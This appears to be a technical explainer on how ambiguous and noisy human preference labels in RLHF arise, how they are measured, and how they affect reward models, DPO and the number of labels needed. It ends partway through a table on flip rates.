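# Ambiguous and noisy human preference labels in RLHF and their effect on learning efficiency

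## How human comparisons become a reward, and what makes one ambiguous

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between its responses. A rater reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. A training program uses many such choices to build a numerical score, called the reward, and then adjusts the language model to produce responses that score highly. Developers use RLHF for qualities that no program can check, such as clarity or tact. Sometimes one response is plainly better, but often the two are so close that the choice is nearly random, and the label that records it carries little information about which response deserves the higher reward.

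People find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Lambert counts this among the main reasons RLHF works in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The preferred response need not be correct, because a model can still learn from which of two wrong responses is less wrong.

The classic example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. According to Lambert, the recipe of that period began with roughly 10,000 example answers; OpenAI then trained a reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts and ran reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts. Leading models now go through many rounds of training, and automatic checks of correctness supply much of the reward in mathematics and coding. Human preferences still matter where no such check exists. The last training stage of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, for example, combines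 automatic checks with reward models for general preferences.

### From choices to scores

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides the standard RLHF procedure into three phases. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on high-quality answers. Second, this model writes two responses to each prompt, raters choose between them, and another network, the reward model, learns to score responses in agreement with those choices. Third, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. A prompt and its two responses form a comparison, or pair.

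A preference label contains less information than the judgement behind it. Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with no midpoint, so raters could not declare a tie. Other forms have five points, with a tie in the middle. According to Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of the course accompanying the textbook, almost everyone then reduces the answer to a winner and a loser for training. A rater who barely preferred A and a rater who found B unreadable therefore produce the same training label.

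Getting from winners and losers to scores takes a statistical assumption. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response has a true reward r, and that the chance of a rater picking A over B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(rater picks A) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function, σ, is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The reward gap is the difference between the two responses' true rewards. The win probability, p, is the chance that the rater picks the better response, and the edge is p minus one half.

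| Reward gap | Win probability | Edge | Expected split of 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 50–50 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 55–45 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 73–27 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 90–10 |

A pair in the top two rows is a near-tie. The reward units have no meaning outside the formula. Win probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them. Other curves would also work. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) treats Bradley–Terry as one member of a family that includes Thurstone's 1927 model, which uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one, and models with a tie option.

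Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Each comparison contributes a log-loss,

loss = −log σ(s(winner) − s(loser)),

where s is the score from the reward model. Suppose the reward model currently scores A 2.2 above B. A label in favour of A adds a loss of 0.11, and a label in favour of B adds 2.30. The correction that a label produces is proportional to 1 − σ(s(winner) − s(loser)), which is 0.10 for the expected label and 0.90 for the surprising one. So one reversed label on a clear pair pulls the scores about nine times as hard as one correct label.

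### From scores to a trained language model

The reinforcement learning here is simpler than in games or robotics. There is one prompt, one response and one reward, and the response has no influence on which prompt comes next. The training program searches for the language model that maximizes

average reward − β × KL(trained model, starting model).

The KL divergence measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point. It is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities, averaged over the trained model's responses. Developers set β, and a larger β keeps the model closer to that starting point. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on responses like those it learned from, and without the penalty the language model may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

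Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that their paper introduced, does without a separate reward model. It exploits the fact that the penalized objective has an exact solution. Write π₀(y) for the probability of response y under the starting model and π(y) for its probability under the best possible trained model. Then π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

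r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant that depends only on the prompt.

Nobody can cheaply compute that constant, but nobody has to, because Bradley–Terry uses only differences and the constant cancels. Putting the expression into the log-loss gives the DPO objective:

loss = −log σ( β log(π(winner)/π₀(winner)) − β log(π(loser)/π₀(loser)) )

The program minimizes this loss directly over the language model, with no reinforcement learning step. In the 2023 experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed the older procedure. Bad labels still affect training, because they enter through the same logistic curve and the update again gives most weight to the labels that contradict what the model has learned so far.

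In the exact solution, training multiplies the odds between two responses by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards. With β at 0.1, a learned gap of only 0.2 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, so a mistake about a near-tie can visibly change what the model writes.

### Four sources of an unreliable label

A label is ambiguous if different raters, or the same rater asked twice, would often choose differently between the two responses in that pair. Labels can be unreliable for quite different reasons, and a dataset that records only winners and losers does not show which reason applies. The four pairs below are invented examples.

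One kind of ambiguous comparison is a near-tie. For example, a user asks at what temperature water boils at sea level. Response A is "100 °C, or 212 °F." Response B is "Water boils at 100 °C (212 °F) at sea level." The rater has to pick one. Lambert reproduces a real case in which ChatGPT offered two completions with almost the same content and asked for a preference.

Raters also make slips, such as clicking the wrong button or skimming, which can produce a false label even when the pair is unambiguous. For example, a user asks whether 91 is a prime number; A answers that it is 7 times 13, and B answers that it is prime. A rater who knows that A is right might still choose B by mistake. The flip rate is the probability that a recorded label is the reverse of the rater's true choice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a likely slip from a dataset of ratings out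 of 100. An annotator rated a response that merely repeated the prompt 1 on one occasion, but on another gave it 47, presumably without reading it.

Raters may also want different things. Suppose a user writes that her dog died this morning and that she has a shift at noon. Response A explains how to ask for the day off and drafts the message. Response B offers sympathy and asks about the dog. One rater thinks "helpful" means practical and always picks A, while another thinks it means comforting and always picks B. Retesting each rater would show no inconsistency. Their disagreement may come from different values, in which case a developer might personalize the model, or from different readings of the same instruction, in which case the developer should rewrite the instruction.

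The last source of ambiguity is a rater with no settled opinion. Suppose a user asks whether it is wrong to keep an octopus in an aquarium. Response A says that it probably is, given how intelligent the animal is, while response B sets out both sides without giving a verdict. The rater has never thought about the question and picks B because it comes first; she would have picked A if the order were reversed. Survey researchers have known about this problem since 1964, when Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave answers with little relation to their earlier ones. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes, where there is no preference to measure, from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. Their example of a non-attitude is an annotator who rated the same reply to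 "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another annotator rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, plausibly because neutrality can seem balanced at one time and evasive at another.

They sorted 44 such self-contradictions, all on identical text, and attributed 25 to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, 4 to measurement failures such as careless reading, and 1 to a real but unsettled attitude. These proportions may not hold for RLHF comparisons, because the annotators were scoring single responses and the sorting took judgement. The paper also concedes that choosing between two concrete responses is sometimes more direct than answering an abstract survey question, and that raters probably have stable preferences where the difference in quality is clear.

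### What the Bradley–Terry model allows for

The Bradley–Terry model already accounts for near-ties. When two responses differ in reward by 0.2, it predicts that about 45 labels in 100 will favor the slightly worse one, so those labels are not errors under the model. If labels split 55–45, the slope of the average loss with respect to the learned gap is σ(gap) − 0.55, which reaches zero when the gap is about 0.2. With enough labels, the reward model therefore learns the correct gap from near-ties, although they slow its learning.

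Some inconsistency in raters' choices is even useful. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that if raters always picked the better option, the best policy (the rule by which a system chooses what to do) could be impossible to identify. Such choices would reveal only the order of the options, not the distances between them. Suppose raters always rank X above Y and Y above Z. We can't tell from this ranking whether a system that always delivers Y is better than one that delivers X half the time and Z the other half. We could tell if raters split 55–45 on one pair and 90–10 on the other, because the splits show how far apart the options are. The order would be enough for a system that only ever has to output its single best response, but the KL penalty trades reward against drift, and that trade depends on the distances.

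The other three sources break the model's assumptions that all raters share one reward function and that the chance of an unexpected choice depends only on the gap. Slips, for example, happen on easy pairs as well as hard ones. Suppose slips flip 3% of labels, whatever the gap. A true gap of 5 should give a win probability of 0.993, but slips lower the recorded share of wins to 0.964 and the fitted gap to 3.3. A true gap of 0.2 falls only to 0.19. Slips therefore shrink the largest gaps most, which are the ones a developer would most want to preserve.

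Suppose that half the raters favour A with a gap of 2.2 and the other half favour B by as much. Each rater would pick their own favourite nine times in ten, but the labels split 50–50 and the fitted gap is zero, just as for the two sentences about boiling water. Collecting more labels of the same kind only makes the estimate of zero more certain.

When raters have no settled preference, the damage depends on what sways their choice. If they are swayed by the order of the responses on the screen, and the software shuffles that order, the effects cancel and the pair looks like a tie. If they are swayed by something in the text, such as a confident opening, the effects don't cancel, and the reward model learns to score confident openings highly. Ghafouri and colleagues make the general point about random utility models, the family that includes Bradley–Terry. An annotator who picks A in 75%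 of contexts may have a real but weak preference, equivalent to a reward gap of 1.1, and training on it is defensible. But the same 75% may come from wording or presentation order, with no stable preference.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that these cases call for different treatment: discarding the label, repairing the question, or keeping the disagreement. They accept that richer noise models exist, with separate parameters for each annotator and each item, but argue that handling every case with one such model would blur these distinctions. They also report that, in a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale than the more consistent ones did. This is evidence against treating inconsistency as noise that averages out. They leave open whether sorting or filtering labels along these lines produces a better reward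 model.

### Regret and sample efficiency

The harm from bad labels is usually measured by regret, which is the true reward of the best response minus the true reward of the response that the learned reward ranks first, averaged over prompts. Suppose the top-ranked response has a true reward 0.2 below the best on a cooking question and 2.5 below the best on a question about drug doses. If those were the only two prompts, the regret would be 1.35, nearly all of it from the second. This definition, which Luo and colleagues use, assumes that the system always outputs its top-ranked response. That is a simplification, since a model trained with a KL penalty still spreads its probability over many responses.

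A method is more sample-efficient if it needs fewer comparisons to bring regret below a chosen level. Wang and colleagues distinguish the number of trials a learning program runs from the number of questions people must answer. The second number is the one that matters for labels, because human labor is expensive. Lambert treats a contract of about $500,000 for preference data as small.

When two responses are nearly equal, ranking the wrong one first adds almost nothing to regret, but a label that fails to separate them still lowers efficiency because it uses as much of the labeling budget as any other. Luo and colleagues suggest that RLHF can manage with relatively few comparisons because human preferences are rich in information, but that this advantage depends on the preferences being clear. The questions are therefore how many extra comparisons ambiguous labels require, how much regret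 they cause that more comparisons can't remove, and how much faster a reward model can learn when raters clearly prefer the best response.

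## Measuring how ambiguous the labels are and finding the cause

To estimate how much ambiguous labels will affect learning, a developer must first find out how common they are. Most preference datasets cannot be used to measure this because they hold only one vote per pair. The developer can instead draw a random sample of pairs, have several raters label each one, and show some raters the same pair again later. The sample has to be random because selecting pairs that look difficult would exaggerate the problem.

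### Counting the votes on each pair

Developers usually report agreement, the share of pairs on which two raters choose the same response. If each rater picks the better response with probability p, they agree when both pick it or neither does:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

The rate at which raters agree doesn't determine how many pairs are near-ties. Suppose two raters agree on 73% of pairs. Every pair could have p = 0.84, since 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73, in which case none are near-ties. Or everyone could agree on 46% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 54%, since 0.46 × 1 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73. Expected agreement on a pair is ½ + 2e², where e = p − ½ is the edge. Average agreement over a dataset therefore depends only on the average squared edge, which is about 0.115 in both cases.

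A third vote per pair doesn't help distinguish the two datasets. If p is the probability that a rater prefers the first response, two raters agree with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p), and three are unanimous with probability 1 − 3p(1 − p). Both formulas depend on p only through p(1 − p), so the average agreement between two raters already determines how often three would be unanimous. Distinguishing the datasets takes at least four votes per pair.

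| Votes per pair | Split | p = 0.84 on every pair | 46% unanimous, 54% coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3–0 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 2–1 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 4–0 | 50% | 53% |
| 4 | 3–1 | 39% | 27% |
| 4 | 2–2 | 11% | 20% |
| 5 | 5–0 | 42% | 49% |
| 5 | 4–1 | 40% | 17% |
| 5 | 3–2 | 18% | 34% |

The developer should therefore collect four or five votes on each sampled pair and plot how many pairs show each split. Two hundred pairs with five votes each (1,000 labels) would be enough to tell these two datasets apart, because their shares of 3–2 splits differ by 16 percentage points and the sampling error on the share is about 3 points. Real datasets contain a range of win probabilities, so their plots are less distinct. The plot is also more informative about the dataset than about any one pair, since a pair with p = 0.84 still comes out 3–2 almost one time in five.

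### Asking the same rater twice

Vote counts cannot distinguish a near-tie, such as the two sentences about boiling water, from a pair that divides raters into camps, such as the two replies to the woman whose dog has died. Two different raters agree about half the time in both cases. But if each camp picks its own favourite nine times in ten, one rater who sees the dog pair twice gives the same answer 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), compared with 50% for the boiling water pair. When raters agree with themselves much more often than with each other, that is evidence of real differences between people.

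Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each rater 5–8% of their items a second time, at least 20 other items later and preferably in another session, so that raters cannot simply remember their answers. In their cost estimate, five raters label 2,000 items each at $0.50 per label, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

One recommendation is to give each rater at least 15 to 20 repeated items. That is enough to catch someone who answers at random, but too few to measure self-agreement precisely. With 20 repeats, a rater whose true self-agreement is 80% will often score anywhere between 60% and 95%.

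When the items are pairs, the software should reverse the order of the responses in about half of the repeats. Otherwise, a rater who always picks the first response looks perfectly consistent. The repeats should also include some pairs with an obvious winner. Ghafouri and colleagues take self-agreement near 50% as a likely sign that the rater has no preference, but a careful rater would score just as low on near-ties, so only poor self-agreement on easy pairs is evidence that the rater is unreliable.

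### Published noise rates

Few developers publish repeated votes. More often they publish a noise rate, the share of labels that disagree with some reference, and the rate depends heavily on the reference. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) compiles rates from earlier work and puts the usual range at 20–40%. It defines noise as disagreement with the ground truth, such as domain experts' choices. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses an automatic tool to estimate rates for five public datasets.

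| Labels from | Dataset | Noise rate | Reference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | MT-Bench (test questions for chatbots) | 19–37% | Ground truth, such as experts | Gao and colleagues |
| AI judges | MT-Bench | 15–34% | Ground truth | Gao and colleagues |
| AI judges | Chatbot Arena (visitors vote between chatbots) | 22–36% | Ground truth | Gao and colleagues |
| Reward models | Summaries of Reddit posts | 21–27% | Ground truth | Gao and colleagues |
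| Reward models | SHP (preferences from votes on Reddit) | 26% | Ground truth | Gao and colleagues |
| People | HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data) | 39% | Model predictions | Pan and colleagues |
| People | SHP | 48% | Model predictions | Pan and colleagues |
| People | HelpSteer | 3.6% | Model predictions | Pan and colleagues |
| A language model | UltraFeedback | 6.1% | Model predictions | Pan and colleagues |
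| People and a language model | PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.4% | Model predictions | Pan and colleagues |

Gao and colleagues use "ground truth" to mean more than one thing and do not say which meaning applies to each row. For reward models, it is probably the human label that the model was trying to predict.

Even with a good reference, the noise rate is not the share of labels that are mistakes. Suppose that raters choose the response with the higher true reward with probability p = 0.84 on every pair, and that they never make a mistake. A rater will still disagree with a single expert on 2p(1 − p), or 27%, of the pairs, if the expert's choices vary in the same way. The rate falls to 18% against the majority of five such experts and to 16% against the true rewards. Comparison with single expert votes would produce the older figures of 20–40% if p lay between about 0.72 and 0.89, so those figures are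 compatible with raters who made no mistakes but had close calls to judge.

The 39% for HH-RLHF comes from Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding mislabelled data. Cleanlab needs a classifier that predicts each label from the text, and it uses predictions for examples that the classifier did not train on. For each label, it averages the classifier's confidence in that label over the examples that carry it. It then flags an example if the classifier's confidence in a different label is higher than the average for that different label. Pan and colleagues divided the number of flagged examples by the total. They do not say which classifier they used.

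Unlike a comparison with experts, this kind of estimate counts a rater's correct label as noise when the classifier is wrong. It also counts a bad label as clean when the classifier and the rater share a bias, such as a preference for long answers. Near-ties may also be counted as clean, since a good classifier gives both answers similar probabilities. The 6% estimate for UltraFeedback therefore mainly shows that a language model's labels are predictable, not that they are correct.

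The HH-RLHF and SHP figures may also be inflated because the classifier seems to have judged each response on its own, without the response it was compared with. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, almost exactly twice the 161,000 training comparisons that Gao and colleagues report for the Anthropic data. Judging responses separately is a problem because a good response can lose to a better one. If pairs of responses are drawn at random from the same range of quality and a judge always picks the better one, a response that is better than 60% of the others wins 60% of its comparisons. The best guess for that response is "winner", which is wrong 40% of the time. Averaged over all responses, the best possible guess contradicts 25% of the labels, even though every label is correct. Cleanlab flags only the more confident contradictions, so it would report a lower figure, but not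 zero.

SHP gives some support for this reading. Reward models disagreed with its labels on 26% of pairs in the older table, and Cleanlab flagged 48% of its samples. The 39% for HH-RLHF is not a reliable estimate of how often raters chose wrongly.

### Consistency checks on real ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues compare raters with themselves, which avoids having to find a reference. They rank answers by how much information they carry about people's values. Answers from people with no opinion carry none, and neither do measurement failures. Constructed preferences carry some, though they may change with the context, and genuine preferences carry the most.

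A single answer can't show where on this spectrum it belongs. The checks therefore put the same question under different conditions.

| What the developer changes | What an inconsistent answer suggests |
|---|---|
| The time: the same item in a later session | No opinion |
| The wording: another phrasing with the same meaning | A preference constructed from surface features |
| The order of the two responses | A rater who is saving effort or anchoring on what came first |
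| The item: a different question about the same value | No coherent position, or a real but unsettled one |

All four checks miss cases where raters interpret an instruction differently, because each rater applies their own interpretation consistently. Finding these cases requires interviewing raters or testing statistically whether groups of raters respond differently to particular items.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the checks to PRISM, in which people talk to language models and score the replies, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. They chose these datasets because raters rarely see the same item twice in the more widely used RLHF datasets, which is a reason to build repeats into new ones.

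One study counted a rater as inconsistent when two scores for closely similar items differed by at least 15 points. This happened in 136 of 683 cases in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). The PRISM figure is uncertain because 55% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent in a robustness check in the same study, at the same similarity threshold. Also, in about half of the 136 cases the two replies were not identical, so a different score could have been justified.

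In only 44 cases did a rater contradict themselves on the same prompt, reply and model, and the researchers sorted these by cause. They put all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, in the "no opinion" group, along with 7 of the 8 on factual questions and none of the 18 on subjective, value-laden or task-based content. This pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers used the type of content as one of the grounds for sorting. They also looked only at inconsistent cases, so the 44 cannot be used to estimate how often people contradict themselves on identical material.

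The wording test used seven pairs of prompts from PluriHarms. The researchers judged that three of the pairs asked for the same thing in different words. Raters scored the two versions more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's output by manipulating boron while suppressing automatic shutdown.

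Averaging over more raters would remove this noise for one of these pairs but not for another. On two questions about reverse-engineering software, 22% of raters changed their rating by more than 30 points from one question to the other, but the changes largely cancelled out, leaving means of 48.2 and 49.3. On the reactor pair, 24% changed their rating by that much, and the means differed, at 79.6 and 64.7. Three pairs are too few to tell which case is more typical, and a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

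The other four pairs differed in substance, so one prompt in each pair should have seemed more harmful. In 7.9% of cases, raters scored the wrong prompt as more harmful by more than 15 points.

The most striking results concern majority verdicts on harm. For each rater and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, the researchers calculated an inconsistency ratio:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected from as many of the rater's scores drawn at random

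A ratio well below 1 means that the rater treats prompts on the same theme alike. The 13-point difference mentioned earlier is the gap in mean harm ratings between raters with below-median ratios, who gave higher ratings, and the rest. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points, half that gap, although Ghafouri and colleagues write in their abstract that filtering out inconsistent raters shifts mean ratings by over 13 points.

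They also report that filtering flips the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five raters and recorded whether most scored its harm above 50. The verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The paper doesn't give the total number of prompts for this analysis, so it is unclear how these counts produce 18.6%. It also doesn't compare filtering with dropping half of the raters at random, which would flip some close verdicts too.

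The ratio also isn't based on repeated answers to the same question. Someone who gives 100 to every prompt about child abuse gets a ratio near zero, while someone who rates mild prompts lower than severe ones gets a higher ratio. Part of the link between consistency and strictness may therefore come from raters who cluster at the top of the scale. The results still give a developer good reason to check whether inconsistent raters lean in one direction, but they don't establish that the stricter raters are closer to the truth.

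In a study of 97 raters, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for predictors of inconsistency, including age, education, politics and psychological measures, and found none of practical use. Developers therefore have little basis for screening out inconsistent raters in advance. Differences between themes accounted for more than four times as much of the variance as differences between raters (0.036 against 0.008). They add that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. A developer who finds many contradictions should therefore examine the questions before dismissing the raters.

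### Errors or opinions

When five raters split 3–2, the traditional view is that their votes are noisy readings of one true preference, so the developer takes the majority label or discards the pair. The published version of Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset, for example, leaves out pairs with high disagreement. The other view is that the split reflects real differences in what people prefer, and that a reward model loses information if it can't represent them.

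Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, argued for the second view using the individual votes behind two datasets. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 with three to five. The researchers called a pair diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless all the votes were ties or slight preferences. This was true of 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who considered it significantly better.

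These shares alone don't show that raters hold different opinions. If p were 0.84 on every pair and all raters had the same tastes, four raters would still split on half the pairs. The strong preferences in both directions are better evidence of real disagreement, because near-ties should mostly produce weak preferences.

The researchers also read pairs that raters disagreed on and recorded possible causes. They developed their categories of causes on 100 pairs from each dataset, and three of them then independently labelled 50 more from each. They could assign several causes to one pair.

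| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Refusals were another source of disagreement, especially in MultiPref, where raters disagreed about whether and how a model should refuse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from raters' individual preferences rather than mistakes.

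Their method can't fully support that conclusion. It shows that the responses differed in length, say, and that a reasonable person could care about length, but not that the raters who disagreed did care or would choose the same way again. The researchers agreed only moderately about the causes, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 14–24% of split pairs in which a response contained an error fit the traditional view, because some raters probably missed the error.

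To test the traditional view, Pan and colleagues took three datasets with low estimated noise, treated their labels as true, flipped some of them, and measured how well different training methods recovered the originals. Such experiments show whether a method can correct known errors, but not whether the minority in a real 3–2 split was wrong, because the setup gives every item one correct label.

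### Reward models that represent disagreement

A reward model should be less sure about a pair that divides people, whatever the cause of the split. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on Llama 3 8B, a small 2024 model, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. One model, trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings, predicted helpfulness on a five-point scale. It scored its preferred response 1.57 points above the other when raters agreed on a winner and 1.22 points above when they diverged. The gap was 1.34 when some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, so the model's confidence barely reflected the conflict. The average gap can't fall to zero because it is always measured from the response the model prefers, but it was lower, at 0.86, even for pairs that most raters called ties.

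Majority voting is one reason for this overconfidence. If raters pick the better response 60% of the time, the majority of five picks it 68% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model trained on the majority labels will learn a reward gap of 0.77, instead of the 0.41 it would learn from the individual votes. When Zhang and colleagues trained on every vote, their Bradley–Terry model for MultiPref became less certain, and its average win probability on agreed pairs dropped from 0.79 to 0.67. But they reported that the models still treated diverging pairs much like agreed ones.

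A single score per response also can't distinguish indifference from conflict. Zhang and colleagues therefore represent the reward as a distribution. In the simplest version, each response gets an average score and a spread. The two sentences about boiling water would have similar averages and small spreads, while the two replies about the dog would have similar averages and large spreads. Wins and losses on one pair alone can't reveal the spread, since raters split 50–50 on both pairs. Estimating it requires other information, such as how strongly raters prefer their choice or how the same people vote on other pairs.

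The researchers tested whether distributional reward models could distinguish diverging pairs from agreed ones. They used AUROC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random diverging pair as more contested than a random agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5. Their distributional models scored 0.16 higher than standard reward models. This is direct evidence that the text of a prompt and its responses helps predict disagreement, but it doesn't show whether the disagreement is stable.

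Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proposed a similar method, distributional preference learning, in 2024. Ghafouri and colleagues object that all such methods assume there are preferences to represent. A model trained on the erratic scores for the reply to "Hello" would treat them as a wide range of opinions about greetings, even though people have no such opinions.

A small study suggests that reward models handle near-ties better than conflicting preferences. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) had three annotators estimate how ten people would divide between the two responses in each of 150 pairs from six datasets. They compared these estimates with the predictions of a reward model that was popular at the time. The correlation was 0.80 on prompts with one correct answer but 0.57 on prompts with several acceptable answers. It was almost the same whether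 the two responses were paraphrases of each other (0.63) or not (0.64). This fits the earlier point that the Bradley–Terry model allows for near-ties but not for raters who want different things.

The study is limited because only 26 pairs were paraphrases and the annotators were guessing how hypothetical votes would turn out. Prompts with several acceptable answers also came more often from datasets that the reward model had not trained on. Among datasets it had trained on, the difference is smaller (0.84 against 0.69).

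Padmakumar and colleagues then asked a language model to vote ten times on each training pair and used the split to set a margin, m, which runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote. Their loss is −log σ(s(winner) − s(loser) − m), so the reward model has to separate the two scores further when the simulated votes agree. The correlation on prompts with several acceptable answers rose from 0.57 to 0.63 and barely changed on the others. This modest gain depends on the simulated votes resembling those of real people.

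The most direct way to test whether a 3–2 split reflects real disagreement or noise is to show the same raters the same pair again, but neither side of the dispute has done this. If the two dissenters dissent again, they have a preference, and discarding their votes loses information. If all five raters answer at random, a distributional model would be fitting noise. The existing evidence suggests that the answer depends on the material. Tastes in length and format look like real differences between people, while scores for greetings seem to reflect no preference at all.

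### Matching the remedy to the cause

Remedies can change the labelling task or what the developer does with the votes. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest replacing broad questions such as "which is more helpful?" with separate ones about accuracy, completeness and clarity, and letting raters answer "unsure". When a prompt has several readings, a developer may want the model to ask what the user meant. Zhang and colleagues warn that automatic judges penalize models that do this, because the judges tend to pick a clear winner even where people disagree.

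| Cause | What the measurements show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | Raters disagree with each other and with themselves; preferences are weak | Record a tie or the share of votes |
| Slip | A lone dissenting vote on a clear pair, which the rater reverses when asked again | Relabel the pair or drop the vote |
| Different tastes or values | Raters disagree with each other but repeat their own choices, often with strong preferences | Keep all the votes; learn a distribution or personalize the model |
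| Different readings of the instruction | The same pattern, but interviews show that raters understood the question differently | Rewrite the instruction, with examples |
| Prompt with several readings | Each response suits a different reading of the request | Add context, or reward a response that asks for clarification |
| No opinion | The same rater's answers vary widely on content that gives no reason to | Exclude the votes and offer an "unsure" option |
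| Choice swayed by order or wording | Answers change when the order or wording changes | Shuffle the order and ask about separate qualities |

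## Working out how many labels ambiguity costs

A developer who has estimated how often raters would split on different kinds of pairs can calculate how ambiguity affects the number of labels needed, which depends on what the labels are for. Finding the winner of a near-tie takes hundreds of votes. However, measuring the size of the reward gap takes fewer votes for a near-tie than for a clear pair, and picking the wrong response from a near-tie loses very little reward. The figures in the tables below are calculations, not experimental results, and assume that raters vote independently and, wherever a reward gap appears, that they choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

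### Votes needed to find a winner

Suppose n raters vote on one pair and the developer takes the majority choice. On average, the better response gets n × edge votes more than half. Chance moves its total up or down by a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). The average lead over half grows in proportion to n but the scatter only in proportion to √n, so the majority becomes more reliable as votes accumulate. It is right 95% of the time when the average lead equals 1.645 standard deviations:

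n × edge = 1.645 × √(np(1 − p)), which gives n = 2.71 × p(1 − p) / edge²

Near a tie, p(1 − p) is close to ¼, so the number of votes needed is about 0.68 / edge², which quadruples when the edge is halved.

| Win probability | Reward gap | Edge | Votes for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.01 | about 6,800 |
| 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.05 | about 270 |
| 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.10 | about 65 |
| 0.75 | 1.1 | 0.25 | 9 |
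| 0.90 | 2.2 | 0.40 | 3 |

The formula is unreliable for small numbers of votes, so the last two rows give exact counts. At p = 0.9, a single vote is right 90% of the time and a majority of three is right 97% of the time.

Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking*, prove that the number of comparisons must grow at least as fast as 1/edge² for any method that has to reach a set confidence on every possible set of items without knowing the edges in advance. The proof covers methods that compare A and B indirectly, through a third item, and it holds under Bradley–Terry. They also show how many votes are enough to guarantee the right answer with probability 1 − δ when the edge is at least ε: (1/2ε²) × log(2/δ). For an edge of 0.05 and 95% confidence, that is 738 votes. This is more than 270 because the guarantee rests on a cautious inequality.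 Their procedure stops early if one item pulls far enough ahead, but at 95% confidence it needs at least 21 votes, even if they all agree.

A reward model applies what it learns from one pair to others, so developers don't need 270 votes for every near-tie. Suppose raters prefer replies that open with a direct answer 55% of the time, other things being equal. One vote on each of 270 such pairs reveals this preference as reliably as 270 votes on one pair. Learning one fine distinction therefore takes 270 votes in total, however many pairs it applies to. Ren and colleagues' lower bound doesn't cover this sharing between pairs, because it treats the items as having nothing in common.

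### What random flips add

With a flip rate of ε, the better response is recorded as preferred if the rater picks it and the label does not flip, or if the rater picks the other response and the label flips.

recorded win probability = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = ½ + (1 − 2ε) × edge

Flips therefore multiply the edge by 1 − 2ε. *ROPO* (2024) derives the same formula for DPO, where even the best possible fit to the flipped labels predicts win probabilities whose distance from ½ is multiplied by this factor. Since the number of votes needed grows as 1/edge², flips multiply the number of labels needed by 1/(1 − 2ε)².

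| Flip rate | Share of the edge that remains | Labels needed, relative to no flips | Votes for 95% confidence at p = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 270 |
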